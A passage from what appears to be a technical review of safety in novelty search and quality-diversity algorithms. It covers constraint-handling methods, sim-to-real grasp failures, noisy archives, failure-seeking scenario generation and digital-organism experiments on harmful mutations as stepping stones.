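The reduction in unsafe trials is large, but the constrained robot exceeded the force limit in up to a third of its trials, and in nearly half in the worst case. That may be too many for a fragile machine. Papaspyros and colleagues suggest that methods based on safe regions might be safer but too conservative to perform well. Their trials were simulated, and they chose the limit after preliminary experiments, so the results don't show how often a real iCub would have broken. Reset-free quality-diversity, in which a robot builds its archive on its own hardware without anyone carrying it back to the start, has to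 manage the same risk over many more trials.

### Selective discovery

Ecoffet and colleagues use the term "selective discovery" for the problem of finding desirable candidates without ever evaluating a catastrophic one. They ask how far this is possible and what it takes to achieve it with a given level of confidence, and they propose two benchmarks for measuring this.

In the first, MAP-Elites receives a list of desired niches and a list of forbidden ones. It has to fill the desired niches with solutions that score above a high threshold, without ever discovering a high-scoring solution in a forbidden niche. The designer influences the search through the choice of which elites reproduce. If the niches were kinds of image, the search might have to produce good pictures of tools but no convincing picture of a weapon. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that the algorithm could use how niches are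 related in meaning, so it might avoid breeding from a picture of a knife.

The second benchmark is simpler. Novelty search has to discover as many novel policies as possible without evaluating one that hits a wall.

Both benchmarks are hard because the search has to predict where an untested offspring will land. The search can learn from some mistakes in the MAP-Elites benchmark, because a poor solution in a forbidden niche doesn't count as a failure. In the wall benchmark, a single collision is a failure, so the search needs some other way to know where collisions happen, such as distance readings or a safe seed. The constrained iCub would fail a test this strict in a typical run.

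Published results on either benchmark are hard to find. The balancing experiments by As and colleagues come fairly close to the second. Their agent sought out uncertainty and incurred no safety penalties, but it was learning how its environment worked, not collecting novel policies. Researchers could run the benchmarks without endangering anything by counting simulated collisions as if they were real, much as Papaspyros and colleagues counted excessive forces.

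### Grasps that work only in simulation

Ecoffet and colleagues considered open-ended search too expensive to be practical in the real world in 2020. They therefore expected many of its near-term risks to come from solutions that fail when transferred from simulation to the real world. Roboticists call the difference between simulated and real outcomes the reality gap.

Huber, Hélénon and colleagues (2023) measured this gap for robots that pick up objects in *Domain Randomization for Sim2real Transfer of Automatically Generated Grasping Datasets*. Diversity-seeking algorithms produced grasps in simulation, and the researchers tested 7,183 that had worked there on three real robot arms with 32 household objects. On the real arms, 34 per cent worked, meaning that the object stayed in the gripper after a disturbance.

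The failures had several causes:

- The simulator gave each object a single set of friction values, so some objects slipped out of the real gripper.
- It handled contacts crudely, so some grasps pushed the gripper into the object itself.
- It misjudged how mass was distributed, so the simulated arm could flip an object up by pressing on one side and catch it in the air.
- Some 3D models were wrong. One grasp held a part of a padlock that the real padlock didn't have.
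- Other grasps were simply fragile and failed under small disturbances.

Several of these grasps exploit errors in the simulator. *E2R* (2022), which describes another method for generating varied grasps, warns that favouring diversity in simulation is likely to produce them. The figures from Huber and colleagues fit this moderately well. Their two diversity-search methods had success rates of 31 and 33 per cent, while a variant of MAP-Elites that also optimised grasp stability reached 41 per cent. But they didn't test a purely goal-driven search, which might exploit the same errors. A failed grasp also isn't always harmful, since dropping a foam brick does no damage.

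To find the more reliable grasps, Huber and colleagues used domain randomisation. They simulated each grasp 100 times while randomly varying the object's position, the robot's joints and the friction, and scored it by the fraction of runs that succeeded. These robustness scores correlated only weakly with success on the real robots, with an average coefficient of 0.27. Choosing grasps by score still helped. On one of the arms, the five most robust grasps worked 60 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for randomly chosen ones. When the researchers ran a further search that optimised robustness itself, the top five reached 84 per cent. *Speeding up 6-DoF Grasp Sampling with Quality-Diversity* (2024) reports success rates of 95 per cent for the best grasps with a two-finger gripper on a couple of objects, and 72 per cent with a multi-fingered hand.

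Only the best few grasps in the archive reach these higher rates. An archive can therefore be reasonably safe if the user takes its most robust members, but unsafe if they pick at random.

Ecoffet and colleagues propose a cheaper way to study the gap between simulation and the real world in open-ended search, using two simulators of different accuracy. The search would run in the less accurate one, and the other would stand in for the real world. They suggest trying this with POET, an algorithm that evolves obstacle courses together with agents that can cross them. Some of the physical constants would be altered between the two simulators. The test would be quick to repeat, but it would miss any error that both simulators share.

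### Elites that got lucky

An archive can also be misleading when the simulator is right on average but its outcomes vary from run to run. Lucky candidates can then displace better ones. If a gait makes the robot fall in one run out of five, it has an 80 per cent chance of passing a single test but about an 11 per cent chance of passing ten in a row. If the search tests each candidate only once, many such gaits can enter the archive as safe.

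Researchers call the archive returned by a noisy search an illusory archive. To build a corrected archive, they re-evaluate each solution many times and place it in a new grid according to its typical result. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) compared several algorithms this way on four simulated robot tasks, with 512 further evaluations per solution. MAP-Elites consistently overestimated its archive the most. On one walking task, its corrected archive was worse than that of an algorithm that tried only random solutions. Flageat and Cully explain that MAP-Elites keeps testing small variations on its elites, which gives similar solutions many chances at a lucky score. In *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms* (2020), collections of behaviours for robot swarms shrank greatly after 100 further evaluations of each solution.

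Flageat and Cully found that testing every new candidate several times before admitting it can hold the search back, apparently because early walkers are unreliable but still useful as parents. On the hardest task, a simulated four-legged robot, they had more success with algorithms that admit candidates quickly and test them again later. This approach suits a simulator, but on a physical robot each extra test risks damage.

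Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, left the search unchanged and repaired its archive afterwards. Their method, ARIA, evaluates many small variations on each elite. It selects for variations that land in the intended cell and, among those, for the ones that perform best. It then fills neighbouring empty cells, starting from the improved elites. In simulated control tasks, the method raised the quality and coverage of a given archive by at least 50 per cent. According to Flageat and colleagues, it needs about ten times as many evaluations as other methods for noisy tasks.

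More testing in the same simulator corrects for luck but not for errors in the simulator's physics. A grasp that depends on unrealistic friction could pass all 512 tests, and a real robot using it could still drop the object.

### Archives of failures

Some researchers deliberately fill an archive with failures. In *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, Nikolaidis (2024) describes a kitchen robot that passes its user trials and then goes into a home. The user forgets to empty a pot of boiling water. The robot lifts the pot, stretches towards a distant stove, reaches the limit of its strength and drops it. A simulation could reveal the danger without injuring anyone, but only if somebody thought to simulate that situation.

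Quality-diversity search can look for such situations automatically. The candidates are scenarios that differ in how objects are arranged and how a simulated person behaves. A scenario scores highly if the robot and the person do badly at their task. The descriptor records features that the testers want to vary, such as how rationally the person acts or how far apart the objects are. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) applies the idea to models that control robots from camera images and language instructions. It groups environments by how the model processes them and counts only the highest failure rate in each group, so finding many versions of one failure adds no more to the score than finding the worst of them.

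Nikolaidis describes using such a search to test a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The robot guesses which object the person wants and moves towards it. When the objects were close together, the search found arrangements that caused failures even with a nearly perfect simulated user. When they were more than a certain distance apart, the robot never ran out of time, because it could tell them apart however erratic the joystick movements were. The researchers used the failures to redesign how the robot chose its movements. Uniform random sampling of scenarios covered much less of the archive and would have shown less clearly when the robot fails.

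Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Admission to Retention* that variety matters because the aim is to find distinct ways a system fails. They tried to make this kind of search more efficient by favouring parents with features associated with offspring that stay in the archive for many generations. On a simulated arm and two walking tasks, a moderate preference for such parents did no better than choosing parents at random, and a strong preference lowered the QD-score.

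A failure archive holds things that nobody should deploy, so its safety depends on how people use it. Engineers can use it as a list of faults to repair. Nikolaidis notes that researchers have also used quality-diversity search to generate varied prompts for testing language models. These prompts can also work outside the laboratory, so sharing them calls for more care than sharing awkward kitchen layouts. In either kind of archive, an empty cell is weak evidence of safety, because the search may have missed a failure there.

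## How do novelty search and quality-diversity handle constraints?

Most designers want an archive without failures, so they must decide how the search should handle a candidate that breaks a constraint. It can discard the candidate, lower its score, repair it, or keep it separate from the feasible candidates as a possible parent. Fitness-based search has used all four methods for decades, but some work badly with a novelty score. Much of the research on constrained novelty search and quality-diversity comes from video games, where an infeasible candidate is typically an unplayable level and testing it takes only computing time.

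### Discarding, penalizing and repairing

The crudest way to handle constraints, called the death penalty, is to give every infeasible candidate a fitness of zero, so that it rarely becomes a parent. Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius explain in *Constrained Novelty Search* that this does little damage when infeasible candidates are rare. When they are common, the search loses whatever useful parts those candidates contained. If the first population has no feasible members, every candidate scores zero, and the algorithm picks parents at random until it happens to produce a feasible candidate.

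A search may not find feasible content by chance. *The Procedural Content Generation Benchmark* (2025) tests algorithms that generate content for a range of games. For Super Mario Bros and Lode Runner, the final populations consistently contained no feasible content. For another game, Elimination, only isolated runs found feasible content under scoring schemes that give infeasible content zero.

A milder treatment subtracts a penalty from an infeasible candidate's fitness, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. Suppose an infeasible robot scores 10 for speed and a feasible one scores 6. With a penalty of 2, the infeasible robot still scores higher, 8 to 6, and the search keeps exploring unusable designs. With a penalty of 9, the infeasible robot drops to 1 and rarely reproduces, which is close to the death penalty.

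Some recent optimisers rank candidates to avoid having to choose a penalty. *Preference-Based Constraint Handling for Multi-Objective Design-Decision Optimisation* (2026) describes one such method, for ordinary optimisation rather than quality-diversity. It places every feasible design above all infeasible ones, which it ranks by how badly they violate the constraints. The method recommends only feasible designs. If it finds none, it reports that and leaves the constraints unchanged.

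Penalties don't transfer directly to novelty search, because a candidate's novelty score also depends on its neighbours. Liapis and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether to lower an infeasible candidate's novelty score or adjust the distance between a feasible candidate and an infeasible neighbour. Suppose a playable level differs from the nearest playable level in 40 per cent of its tiles, but from an unplayable level in only 5 per cent. If the score is the distance to the nearest neighbour and unplayable levels count, the playable level scores 0.05, as a near copy would. If only playable levels count, it scores 0.40. Penalizing the unplayable level's own score would not raise the playable level's score, so Liapis and colleagues prefer never to compare feasible candidates with infeasible ones.

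Repair changes an infeasible candidate until it satisfies the constraints. This helps when the candidate can't run at all, for example because its design gives a part negative mass, which the physics simulator can't handle. But writing a repair procedure takes a lot of knowledge about the problem, and Liapis and colleagues say it is often as hard as solving the problem itself.

### Minimal criteria novelty search

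In 2010 Lehman and Stanley applied the "death penalty" method of constraint handling to novelty search. In their minimal criteria novelty search, a candidate that meets every criterion receives its usual novelty score, and any other receives zero.

They tested the method on two maze tasks. The mazes had no outer walls, so robots evolved for novelty tended to wander outside. Novelty search with minimal criteria solved the tasks more consistently than either ordinary novelty search or fitness-based search. A criterion that rejects robots outside the maze would restrict the search much as outer walls would.

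As with any death penalty, the search is random until some candidate meets the criteria. Lehman and Stanley therefore suggest starting with at least one candidate known to be feasible, which plays a similar role to the safe seed in safe optimisation. On a difficult problem, the designer may have to run a separate search to find that candidate. Suitable criteria can also be hard to define.

Even with a feasible starting candidate, the search can get stuck in one small region of feasible candidates, unable to reach others, because the algorithm almost always replaces infeasible offspring. It misses valuable candidates only if the stepping stones that lead to them are infeasible.

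### Criteria that become stricter

In progressive minimal criteria novelty search (PMCNS), Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2014) replaced the fixed criterion with a minimum fitness score that rises as the population improves. Candidates above the minimum compete on novelty alone.

Suppose the minimum fitness followed the population's median, which rose from 2 to 5. A candidate with a fitness of 4 would keep its novelty score at first and lose it once the median reached 5. Because the minimum starts low, many candidates meet it early on, so the search doesn't begin at random.

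Gomes and colleagues evolved controllers for swarms of robots on two tasks. Their method outperformed fitness-based search, pure novelty search and a weighted sum of novelty and fitness, and it still explored the behaviour space widely. It also beat minimal criteria novelty search with a fixed criterion in another test, where the robots had to keep recharging their batteries to survive.

*SCOPE* (2026) uses a related rule to evolve objectives that guide the search on combinatorial problems. A candidate objective can compete on novelty only if it belongs to a set that meets a quality standard, because novelty alone could preserve objectives that are different but consistently useless.

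A progressive criterion is a poor model for a safety constraint because it is most permissive at the beginning, when the designer has the least evidence about which candidates are dangerous. On a physical robot, the riskiest trials could therefore all come first. Methods that enlarge a known-safe region instead permit the fewest candidates at the start.

### Two populations

Liapis and colleagues avoid comparing feasible candidates with infeasible ones by adapting an older genetic algorithm called FI-2pop, which keeps the two kinds in separate populations. They first described their two versions in *Enhancements to Constrained Novelty Search* (2013). In each generation, both versions go through these steps:

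1. Test every candidate against the constraints and place it in the feasible or the infeasible population.
2. Give each feasible candidate a novelty score, counting as neighbours only feasible candidates from the current population and from an archive of earlier ones.
3. Score each infeasible candidate separately.
4. Breed within each population, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to become parents.
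5. Test the offspring and move any that belong in the other population.

The versions differ in how they score infeasible candidates. Feasible-infeasible novelty search (FINS) gives higher scores to candidates that are closer to satisfying the constraints, which pushes the infeasible population towards the nearest feasible region. Feasible-infeasible dual novelty search (FI2NS) gives higher scores to candidates that differ more from other infeasible candidates, including those in a separate archive. This spreads the infeasible population out, so the search can take longer to find anything feasible but may reach feasible regions that are far apart.

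Feasible parents never mate with infeasible ones, but their genetic material still mixes because a feasible offspring of two infeasible parents joins the feasible population and can breed there. Liapis and colleagues also added an "offspring boost", which makes feasible parents produce at least half of all offspring even if the feasible population is small.

### The game-level experiments

In their experiments, Liapis and colleagues searched over strategy game maps made of passable tiles, impassable tiles, player bases and resources. A map was feasible if every base had a path to every other base and to every resource. A repair procedure corrected the number of bases and resources where necessary, so the experiments tested only the connectivity constraint.

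FINS needs to know how far a map is from being feasible. Liapis and colleagues measured this as:

distance from feasibility = u_b / (B(B − 1)) + u_r / (R · B)

Here B is the number of bases, R is the number of resources, u_b is the number of pairs of bases with no path between them, and u_r is the number of base-resource pairs with no path. For example, a wall might divide a map with two bases and four resources so that each side has one base and two resources. The two bases can't reach each other, which adds 1/2 to the distance. Each base also can't reach two of the resources, so four of the eight base-resource pairs have no path, which adds 4/8. The distance is 1. If the wall instead cut off a single resource from both bases, the distance would be 2/8, or 0.25, and FINS would favor that map as a parent.

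There were three map sizes, and they differed enormously in how often a random map was feasible:

- Small maps had 64 tiles, and about 30,000 in a million random maps were feasible.
- Medium maps had 144 tiles, and 852 in a million were feasible.
- Large maps had 256 tiles, and 10 in a million were feasible.

Each method ran 50 times on each map size, with 100 candidates and 100 generations. The novelty score compared maps tile by tile. The table gives averages for the medium and large maps when offspring came mainly from combining two parents. Diversity is the average fraction of tiles that differ between two feasible maps in the final population.

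| Map | Method | Runs that found a feasible map | First found in generation | Feasible maps at the end | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Ordinary novelty search | 50 of 50 | 7.3 | 1.2 | 0.19 |
| Medium | Minimal criteria | 43 of 50 | 13.4 | 94.7 | 0.30 |
| Medium | FINS | 50 of 50 | 2.6 | 50.1 | 0.42 |
| Medium | FI2NS | 50 of 50 | 8.7 | 47.5 | 0.48 |
| Large | Ordinary novelty search | 34 of 50 | 53.7 | 0.1 | 0.00 |
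| Large | Minimal criteria | 7 of 50 | 43.3 | 85.9 | 0.18 |
| Large | FINS | 50 of 50 | 8.5 | 48.9 | 0.36 |
| Large | FI2NS | 30 of 50 | 60.5 | 44.1 | 0.29 |

Ordinary novelty search often found a feasible map and then lost it in the next generation, because nothing in its score favours feasible maps. Minimal criteria novelty search usually failed on the large maps, as expected given its random start. When it succeeded, it filled the population with feasible maps that resembled one another.

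FINS was the only method that found a feasible large map in every run. FI2NS produced the most diverse medium maps, probably because its scattered infeasible population reached separate feasible regions. On large maps, FI2NS found its first feasible map so late that it had few generations left to diversify. Without the offspring boost, it ended with an average of 1.2 feasible large maps instead of 44.1.

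The advantage of two populations shrank when the researchers produced offspring by mutating a single parent. Every method then found a feasible map in all 50 runs, even for large maps. FINS was still the fastest on these, at 6.2 generations compared with 20.4 for minimal criteria, but the two methods' final diversity was almost the same, at 0.544 and 0.540. Liapis and colleagues caution that their distance measure favours mutation because it compares tiles directly, so any operator that scrambles tiles will seem good at producing variety.

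A feasible starting map also helped the other constrained methods. When the researchers added one hand-made feasible map to the initial population of large maps and combined parents as before, FI2NS overtook FINS in diversity, 0.43 to 0.36, and the diversity of minimal criteria novelty search rose from 0.18 to 0.27. With mutation alone, minimal criteria novelty search produced maps about as diverse as those from the two-population methods. Ordinary novelty search with combined parents still ended with practically no feasible maps, even though it started from the same feasible map.

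Across all comparisons, each two-population method produced significantly more diverse feasible maps than minimal criteria in 28 of 42 cases. Most of the exceptions used populations of 20 or 50. This is reasonable evidence that keeping infeasible candidates helps when feasible ones are rare and the search has no feasible example to start from. Safe optimisation normally starts from a feasible example, so the benefit there may be smaller. All the maps also came from a single kind of game.

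### Two archives in MAP-Elites

*Talakat* (2018) similarly combines MAP-Elites with FI-2pop, to generate levels for "bullet hell" games, in which the player dodges dense patterns of projectiles. In a fraction of a second, some of its randomly generated scripts created millions of the objects that fire the projectiles, which slowed the search badly. The researchers therefore used constrained MAP-Elites, which stores a feasible and an infeasible population in every cell. Feasible levels compete on how playable they are, and infeasible ones on meeting the constraints. An offspring can move to a different cell, population or both.

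*Empowering Quality Diversity in Dungeon Design with Interactive Constrained MAP-Elites* (2019) uses the same arrangement to suggest dungeon rooms to a human designer. According to *Surrogate Infeasible Fitness Acquirement FI-2Pop for Procedural Content Generation* (2022), FI-2pop is the most common choice for generating game content under constraints with MAP-Elites.

Feasible-infeasible MAP-Elites, or FI-MAP-Elites, uses two whole archives instead of two populations per cell. Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis (2023), in *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity*, describe how it works:

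1. The algorithm tests the initial designs and places each one in the feasible or infeasible archive, in the cell that matches its descriptor.
2. It takes parents alternately from the two archives.
3. It mutates a copy of the parent, tests it against the constraints and computes its descriptor.
4. If the offspring is feasible, it goes to the feasible archive and competes with the occupant of its cell on quality. If it is infeasible, it goes to the infeasible archive and competes on closeness to feasibility.

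An offspring can therefore migrate in either direction. The two archives usually share a descriptor, but they don't have to.

Sfikas and colleagues built on this method to generate floor plans for a flat. A feasible plan has to keep each room in one piece, put connected rooms next to each other, place all the doors and windows, and leave interior passages at least half a metre wide. Room sizes must also be close to what the user asked for. Each room's score is the smaller of its actual and requested areas divided by the larger, so a room of 15 square metres scores 0.75 if the user wanted 20. A plan is infeasible if its average room score is below 0.6; otherwise, that average is also the plan's quality score.

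A plan that averages 0.58 but meets every other requirement would therefore go into the infeasible archive. A small change to one room could make its offspring feasible, but plain MAP-Elites with a death penalty would discard the plan. The user sees only feasible plans, while every second parent still comes from the infeasible archive.

The map experiments by Liapis and colleagues tested novelty search, so they are only indirect evidence that a second archive improves MAP-Elites. Alternating between archives on a fixed schedule could even waste effort on problems where most offspring are feasible.

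### Constraint violations as the map

Fioravanzo and Iacca (2019), in *Evaluating MAP-Elites on Constrained Optimization Problems*, kept a single archive and used the constraint violations themselves as the descriptor. Each constraint became one dimension of the grid, with five intervals:

- no violation
- up to 0.0001
- up to 0.01
- up to 1
- more than 1

The elite in each cell is the solution with the lowest objective value at that combination of violations. Infeasible solutions stay in the map, where an engineer can see how much a small violation would lower the objective. This is useful for a constraint such as a budget, which the engineer might be willing to stretch. Safety limits need more care. The maps that Fioravanzo and Iacca drew highlight the solution with the lowest objective value even if it is infeasible, so someone who took the highlighted cell could pick a dangerous design.

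The tests used 18 standard mathematical problems with up to four constraints each, in versions with 10 and 30 variables. Every problem had 25 runs, with 200,000 evaluations per run for 10 variables and 600,000 for 30. The tests covered small mutations, large mutations, and small mutations with crossover (swapping variables between two parents).

With 10 variables, all three settings found a feasible solution in every run on five problems. Those five had only inequality constraints, which require a quantity to stay on one side of a limit. Most of the other problems had equality constraints, which require a quantity to have an exact value, and random mutation rarely produces that value. On seven of the 18 problems, no setting found a feasible solution in any run. The best specialised algorithm on this benchmark found feasible solutions in every run on all 18 problems with 10 variables, and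 on all but one with 30.

Even on the problems that MAP-Elites solved in every run, the objective values it was minimising were usually several orders of magnitude higher than the specialised algorithm's. Fioravanzo and Iacca suggest that MAP-Elites may use too many evaluations on infeasible candidates.

The layout of the grid makes this plausible. Each constraint is divided into five intervals, so a problem with two inequality and two equality constraints has 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 cells. One interval is feasible for each inequality constraint. Two count as feasible for each equality constraint, because the benchmark accepts an error of up to 0.0001. Only four cells are therefore feasible. MAP-Elites picks parents uniformly from the filled cells, so if every cell were filled, fewer than one parent in 150 would be feasible. Fioravanzo and Iacca propose adding a tolerance that shrinks during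 the run, which resembles a progressive minimal criterion.

These results show that keeping diverse infeasible solutions isn't enough to find feasible ones. They provide little evidence about FI-MAP-Elites, which chooses feasible parents for half of its selections once it has any.

New methods for constrained quality-diversity from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis, 2025) includes a robot arm with limited joints among its tests, but its method focuses on learning the behaviour descriptor automatically and does not treat infeasible candidates differently.

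### What the constraints protect

The methods differ in what happens to an infeasible candidate after the search has tested it:

| Method | Is an infeasible candidate evaluated? | May it be a parent? | Can it enter the final archive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary novelty search | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Death penalty or minimal criteria | Yes | Only while nothing feasible exists | Not once feasible candidates exist |
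| Fitness penalty | Yes | Yes, at a disadvantage | Yes, if the penalty is too small |
| Progressive minimal criteria | Yes | Yes, if it passes the current threshold | Possibly, if it entered under an earlier threshold |
| FINS | Yes | Yes, with other infeasible candidates | Not the feasible archive |
| FI2NS | Yes | Yes, with other infeasible candidates | Only a separate infeasible archive |
| FI-MAP-Elites | Yes | Yes | Only a separate infeasible archive |
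| MAP-Elites with violations as descriptor | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a cell that shows its violations |

All of these methods evaluate infeasible candidates, and mostly just keep them out of the archive. This hardly matters for a game map, but preventing harm to a physical robot requires filtering out unsafe candidates before they are tried.

A search that breeds only from feasible parents can still produce many infeasible offspring. In the experiments with large maps and mutation alone, minimal criteria novelty search ended with about 32 feasible maps out of 100. By then, infeasible maps scored zero and couldn't be parents, so about two-thirds of the offspring of feasible parents were infeasible. Mutation changed 5 to 20 per cent of the tiles, and a single impassable tile in the wrong place can block a path. When offspring came mainly from combining two parents, only about 5 medium maps in 100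 were infeasible at the end. For a search on real hardware, the size and type of variation may therefore matter as much as the rule for choosing parents.

The two-population methods evaluate many infeasible candidates by design. FINS ended its runs on large maps with about half its population infeasible. If that share held throughout 100 generations of 100 candidates, about 5,000 of the 10,000 maps would have been infeasible.

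Liapis and colleagues suggest using their methods for walking robots. Existing experiments stop a simulation when the robot's body drops below a set height and give the controller a novelty score of zero. FINS could instead reward robots that fall later or get up again, and FI2NS could reward varied behaviour among those that fall. Either could help a simulated robot learn to walk, but on a physical robot, both would breed from controllers that had already made it fall.

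Simulator error also limits the protection for the archive. FINS and FI-MAP-Elites push infeasible candidates towards the border of the feasible region, so many of those candidates' feasible offspring are likely to lie just inside it. The best solutions are often there too. Liapis and colleagues give the example of a cheap machine part whose risk of failure is close to the safety threshold. Such a part passes the test in simulation, but the real part could fail it if the simulator is slightly wrong. A designer can leave a margin by making the constraint stricter than the real limit, but this makes feasible candidates harder to find.

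## Do safety constraints cut off useful stepping stones?

A stricter safety constraint rules out more candidates, and some of them might have been stepping stones to a good, safe solution. Open-ended search depends on such stepping stones, so a cautious search might cause no harm but find very little. Whether that happens depends on how the safe candidates are connected to one another.

### When a constraint cuts something off

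An evolutionary search moves by small changes, because each offspring is an altered copy of its parent. A constraint costs the search a discovery when all of the following are true:

- The valuable solution is itself safe.
- At least one chain of small changes leads to it from the starting candidates.
- Every such chain passes through a forbidden candidate.

Safety constraints cut off useful stepping stones only if the search also does not breed from forbidden candidates, as in minimal criteria novelty search. The two-population methods avoid this problem by breeding from those candidates.

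Suppose a legged robot is stable when it walks slowly and when it runs, but falls at every speed in between. If mutations can change only its speed, in small steps, the safe region is disconnected. A search that starts from the walking gaits and doesn't breed from robots that fall will never reach the running gaits.

Now suppose that mutations can also lower the robot's body, and that a crouching robot is stable at any speed. The search can then make the robot crouch, speed up, and stand up again. The safe region is connected, but the safe route is longer than the direct one. The constraint therefore delays discoveries instead of preventing them, though if the detour is long enough, the search may run out of budget before completing it.

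Whether a region counts as disconnected also depends on the search, so the same constraint can cripple one search and barely hinder another. A single mutation that can double the robot's speed might jump the gap between walking and running. A designer who already has a safe running gait can put it in the starting archive, so that the search begins with safe gaits on both sides of the gap.

### An example on a line

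A small calculation shows how much a search can lose by avoiding unsafe cells. Seven cells, numbered 0 to 6, lie in a row. Cells 0 to 3 are safe and already filled, cells 4 and 5 are unsafe, and cell 6 is safe, empty and valuable.

The search picks each parent uniformly at random from the candidates allowed to breed. Mutation places the offspring one cell to the left or right of its parent (probability 0.495 each) or three cells to the right (probability 0.01). An offspring that would land outside the row does no harm but is wasted.

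First, suppose the search runs every offspring and discards the unsafe ones. The only way to reach cell 6 is a jump from cell 3. The search picks cell 3 a quarter of the time, so the chance per evaluation is 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025, and the average wait is 1/0.0025 = 400 evaluations. Meanwhile, unsafe offspring keep appearing:

- A step from cell 3 lands in cell 4, with a probability of 0.25 × 0.495 = 0.12375.
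- A jump from cell 1 lands in cell 4, with a probability of 0.0025.
- A jump from cell 2 lands in cell 5, with a probability of 0.0025.

These add up to 0.12875 per evaluation, or 51.5 unsafe evaluations in an average run of 400.

If unsafe offspring may become parents, the search can cross the gap step by step. It fills cell 4 after about 8 evaluations. It then has five parents to choose from and needs about 10 more evaluations to fill cell 5. With six parents, it needs about 12 more to reach cell 6. The total is about 30, though occasional lucky jumps lower the exact average to 28.4. About one evaluation is unsafe in the first stage, two in the second and three in the third, and the exact average for all three stages together is 5.7.

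A perfect filter would identify unsafe offspring before the search ran them. The search would still wait for the jump from cell 3, so it would generate 400 offspring on average, as before, but it would run only the safe ones, about 348.

| Treatment of unsafe offspring | Offspring generated, on average | Unsafe evaluations, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run and discarded | 400 | 51.5 |
| Run and allowed to be parents | 28.4 | 5.7 |
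| Filtered out before running | 400 | 0 |

Discarding unsafe offspring after running them is the worst policy here, because the search takes the risk of each unsafe trial and then loses the stepping stone it produced. Allowing unsafe parents makes the search 14 times faster and, because it finishes sooner, reduces the number of unsafe evaluations to about a ninth.

Whether filtering is better than allowing unsafe parents depends on how much damage an unsafe evaluation does. If the damage from each one is equivalent to c ordinary evaluations, allowing unsafe parents takes the equivalent of 28.4 + 5.7c evaluations on average, while filtering takes about 348 regardless of c. The two are equal when c is about 56. Breeding from fallen robots is therefore better if the repairs after a fall are equivalent to ten evaluations, but filtering is better if they are equivalent to a hundred.

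If a single unsafe evaluation is irrecoverable, say because it destroys the only robot, the ranking reverses. Without a filter, the first unsafe trial comes before cell 6 in 98 per cent of runs, since 0.12875/(0.12875 + 0.0025) = 0.98, so the policy that was fastest now nearly always fails. Whether the search would have bred from the unsafe candidate makes no difference, because the first unsafe trial ends the run. The filtered search is slow, but it reaches cell 6 without losing the robot.

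### Digital organisms without harmful mutations

The line was built to contain a gap, so it can't show whether searches run into such gaps in practice. The best-controlled evidence on that question comes from artificial evolution. *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (Covert, Lenski and colleagues, 2013) studied digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. It compared ordinary populations with populations in which the software blocked harmful mutations.

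The experiments originated in Covert's 2010 dissertation, *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations*. Populations of up to 10,000 programs, each 50 instructions long, evolved for about 45,000 generations. A program's fitness was the rate at which it could copy itself. Programs received extra processing time for performing logic functions, with the largest bonus for the hardest function, EQU.

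A newborn program had a one in four chance of carrying a mutation, and never carried more than one. In the restricted populations, the software tested each mutant before adding it to the population. If the mutant was less fit than its parent, the software either undid the mutation or drew new ones until it found an acceptable one. Covert tried five versions of this ban on harmful mutations, with 50 populations for each. Some versions allowed mutations that reduced fitness by less than 1 per cent, and one also banned lethal mutations.

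Under all five versions, populations ended with significantly lower fitness than the unrestricted populations, but at least one population under each version matched the highest fitness that any unrestricted population reached. Routes to that fitness without a harmful step therefore existed, but most populations didn't find them in the time available. In terms of the robot example, the ban mostly made the route longer.

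Banning only lethal mutations made no significant difference, but this is weak evidence that safety constraints are harmless. A digital organism that can't copy itself leaves no descendants with or without a ban, so it could never have been a stepping stone. A safety constraint could also exclude useful parents, such as a simulated robot that falls over but can still produce offspring.

Covert then asked which harmful mutations had mattered. The direct ancestors of the 50 final winners in the unrestricted populations had accumulated 22,263 mutations, of which 626 had reduced fitness by more than 1 per cent when they appeared. Of these 626, 36 became advantageous because of a later mutation and were still present at the end.

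These 36 harmful mutations might have survived only by luck, so Covert replayed evolution from each of them. For each one, 20 populations started from the program with the mutation and 20 from its parent, and the software blocked further harmful mutations. In 11 of the 36 cases, the populations that started with the harmful mutation ended significantly fitter. In six of those, the difference was at least tenfold. The populations started from the parent were never significantly fitter.

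In one example of such a gap, a mutation lowered fitness by 9 per cent. A later mutation raised fitness about eightfold by making the program perform EQU, but would have lowered it by 99 per cent without the earlier one. In the replays, all 20 populations that started with the harmful mutation evolved EQU, and none of the 20 that started from the parent did. When Covert started 20 more populations from the parent and allowed harmful mutations, 13 evolved EQU. All 13 went through a harmful mutation, though four took a different route from the original.

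Of the 626 harmful mutations that reduced fitness by more than 1 per cent, only 11 were necessary steps, but some of those had large effects. Covert later wrote that nobody can predict which harmful mutation will turn out to be useful. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) likewise notes that stepping stones are not known in advance and may not resemble the final solution. A designer therefore can't write a constraint that forbids dangerous candidates but allows the useful ones among them.

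Covert and colleagues found that raising or lowering the mutation rate substantially reduced or removed the benefit of harmful mutations, but letting programs recombine did not. In the dissertation, populations without neutral mutations (those that leave fitness unchanged) relied more on harmful ones, and populations with neither kind hardly adapted. A constraint probably does more damage if it also blocks neutral moves that could lead around a gap.

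Harmful mutations also became useful in a quite different simulation, one of evolving RNA molecules. In *From Bad to Good*, Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers (2006) found that initially harmful mutations accumulated almost as fast as beneficial ones without impeding evolutionary progress. This was partly because many had become advantageous by the time they spread through the population.

### Stepping stones in quality-diversity search

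Digital organisms compete on fitness, but a quality-diversity archive keeps candidates that perform poorly overall, as long as they are the best in their cell. In *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019) tested whether keeping these candidates helps the search reach a specific goal.

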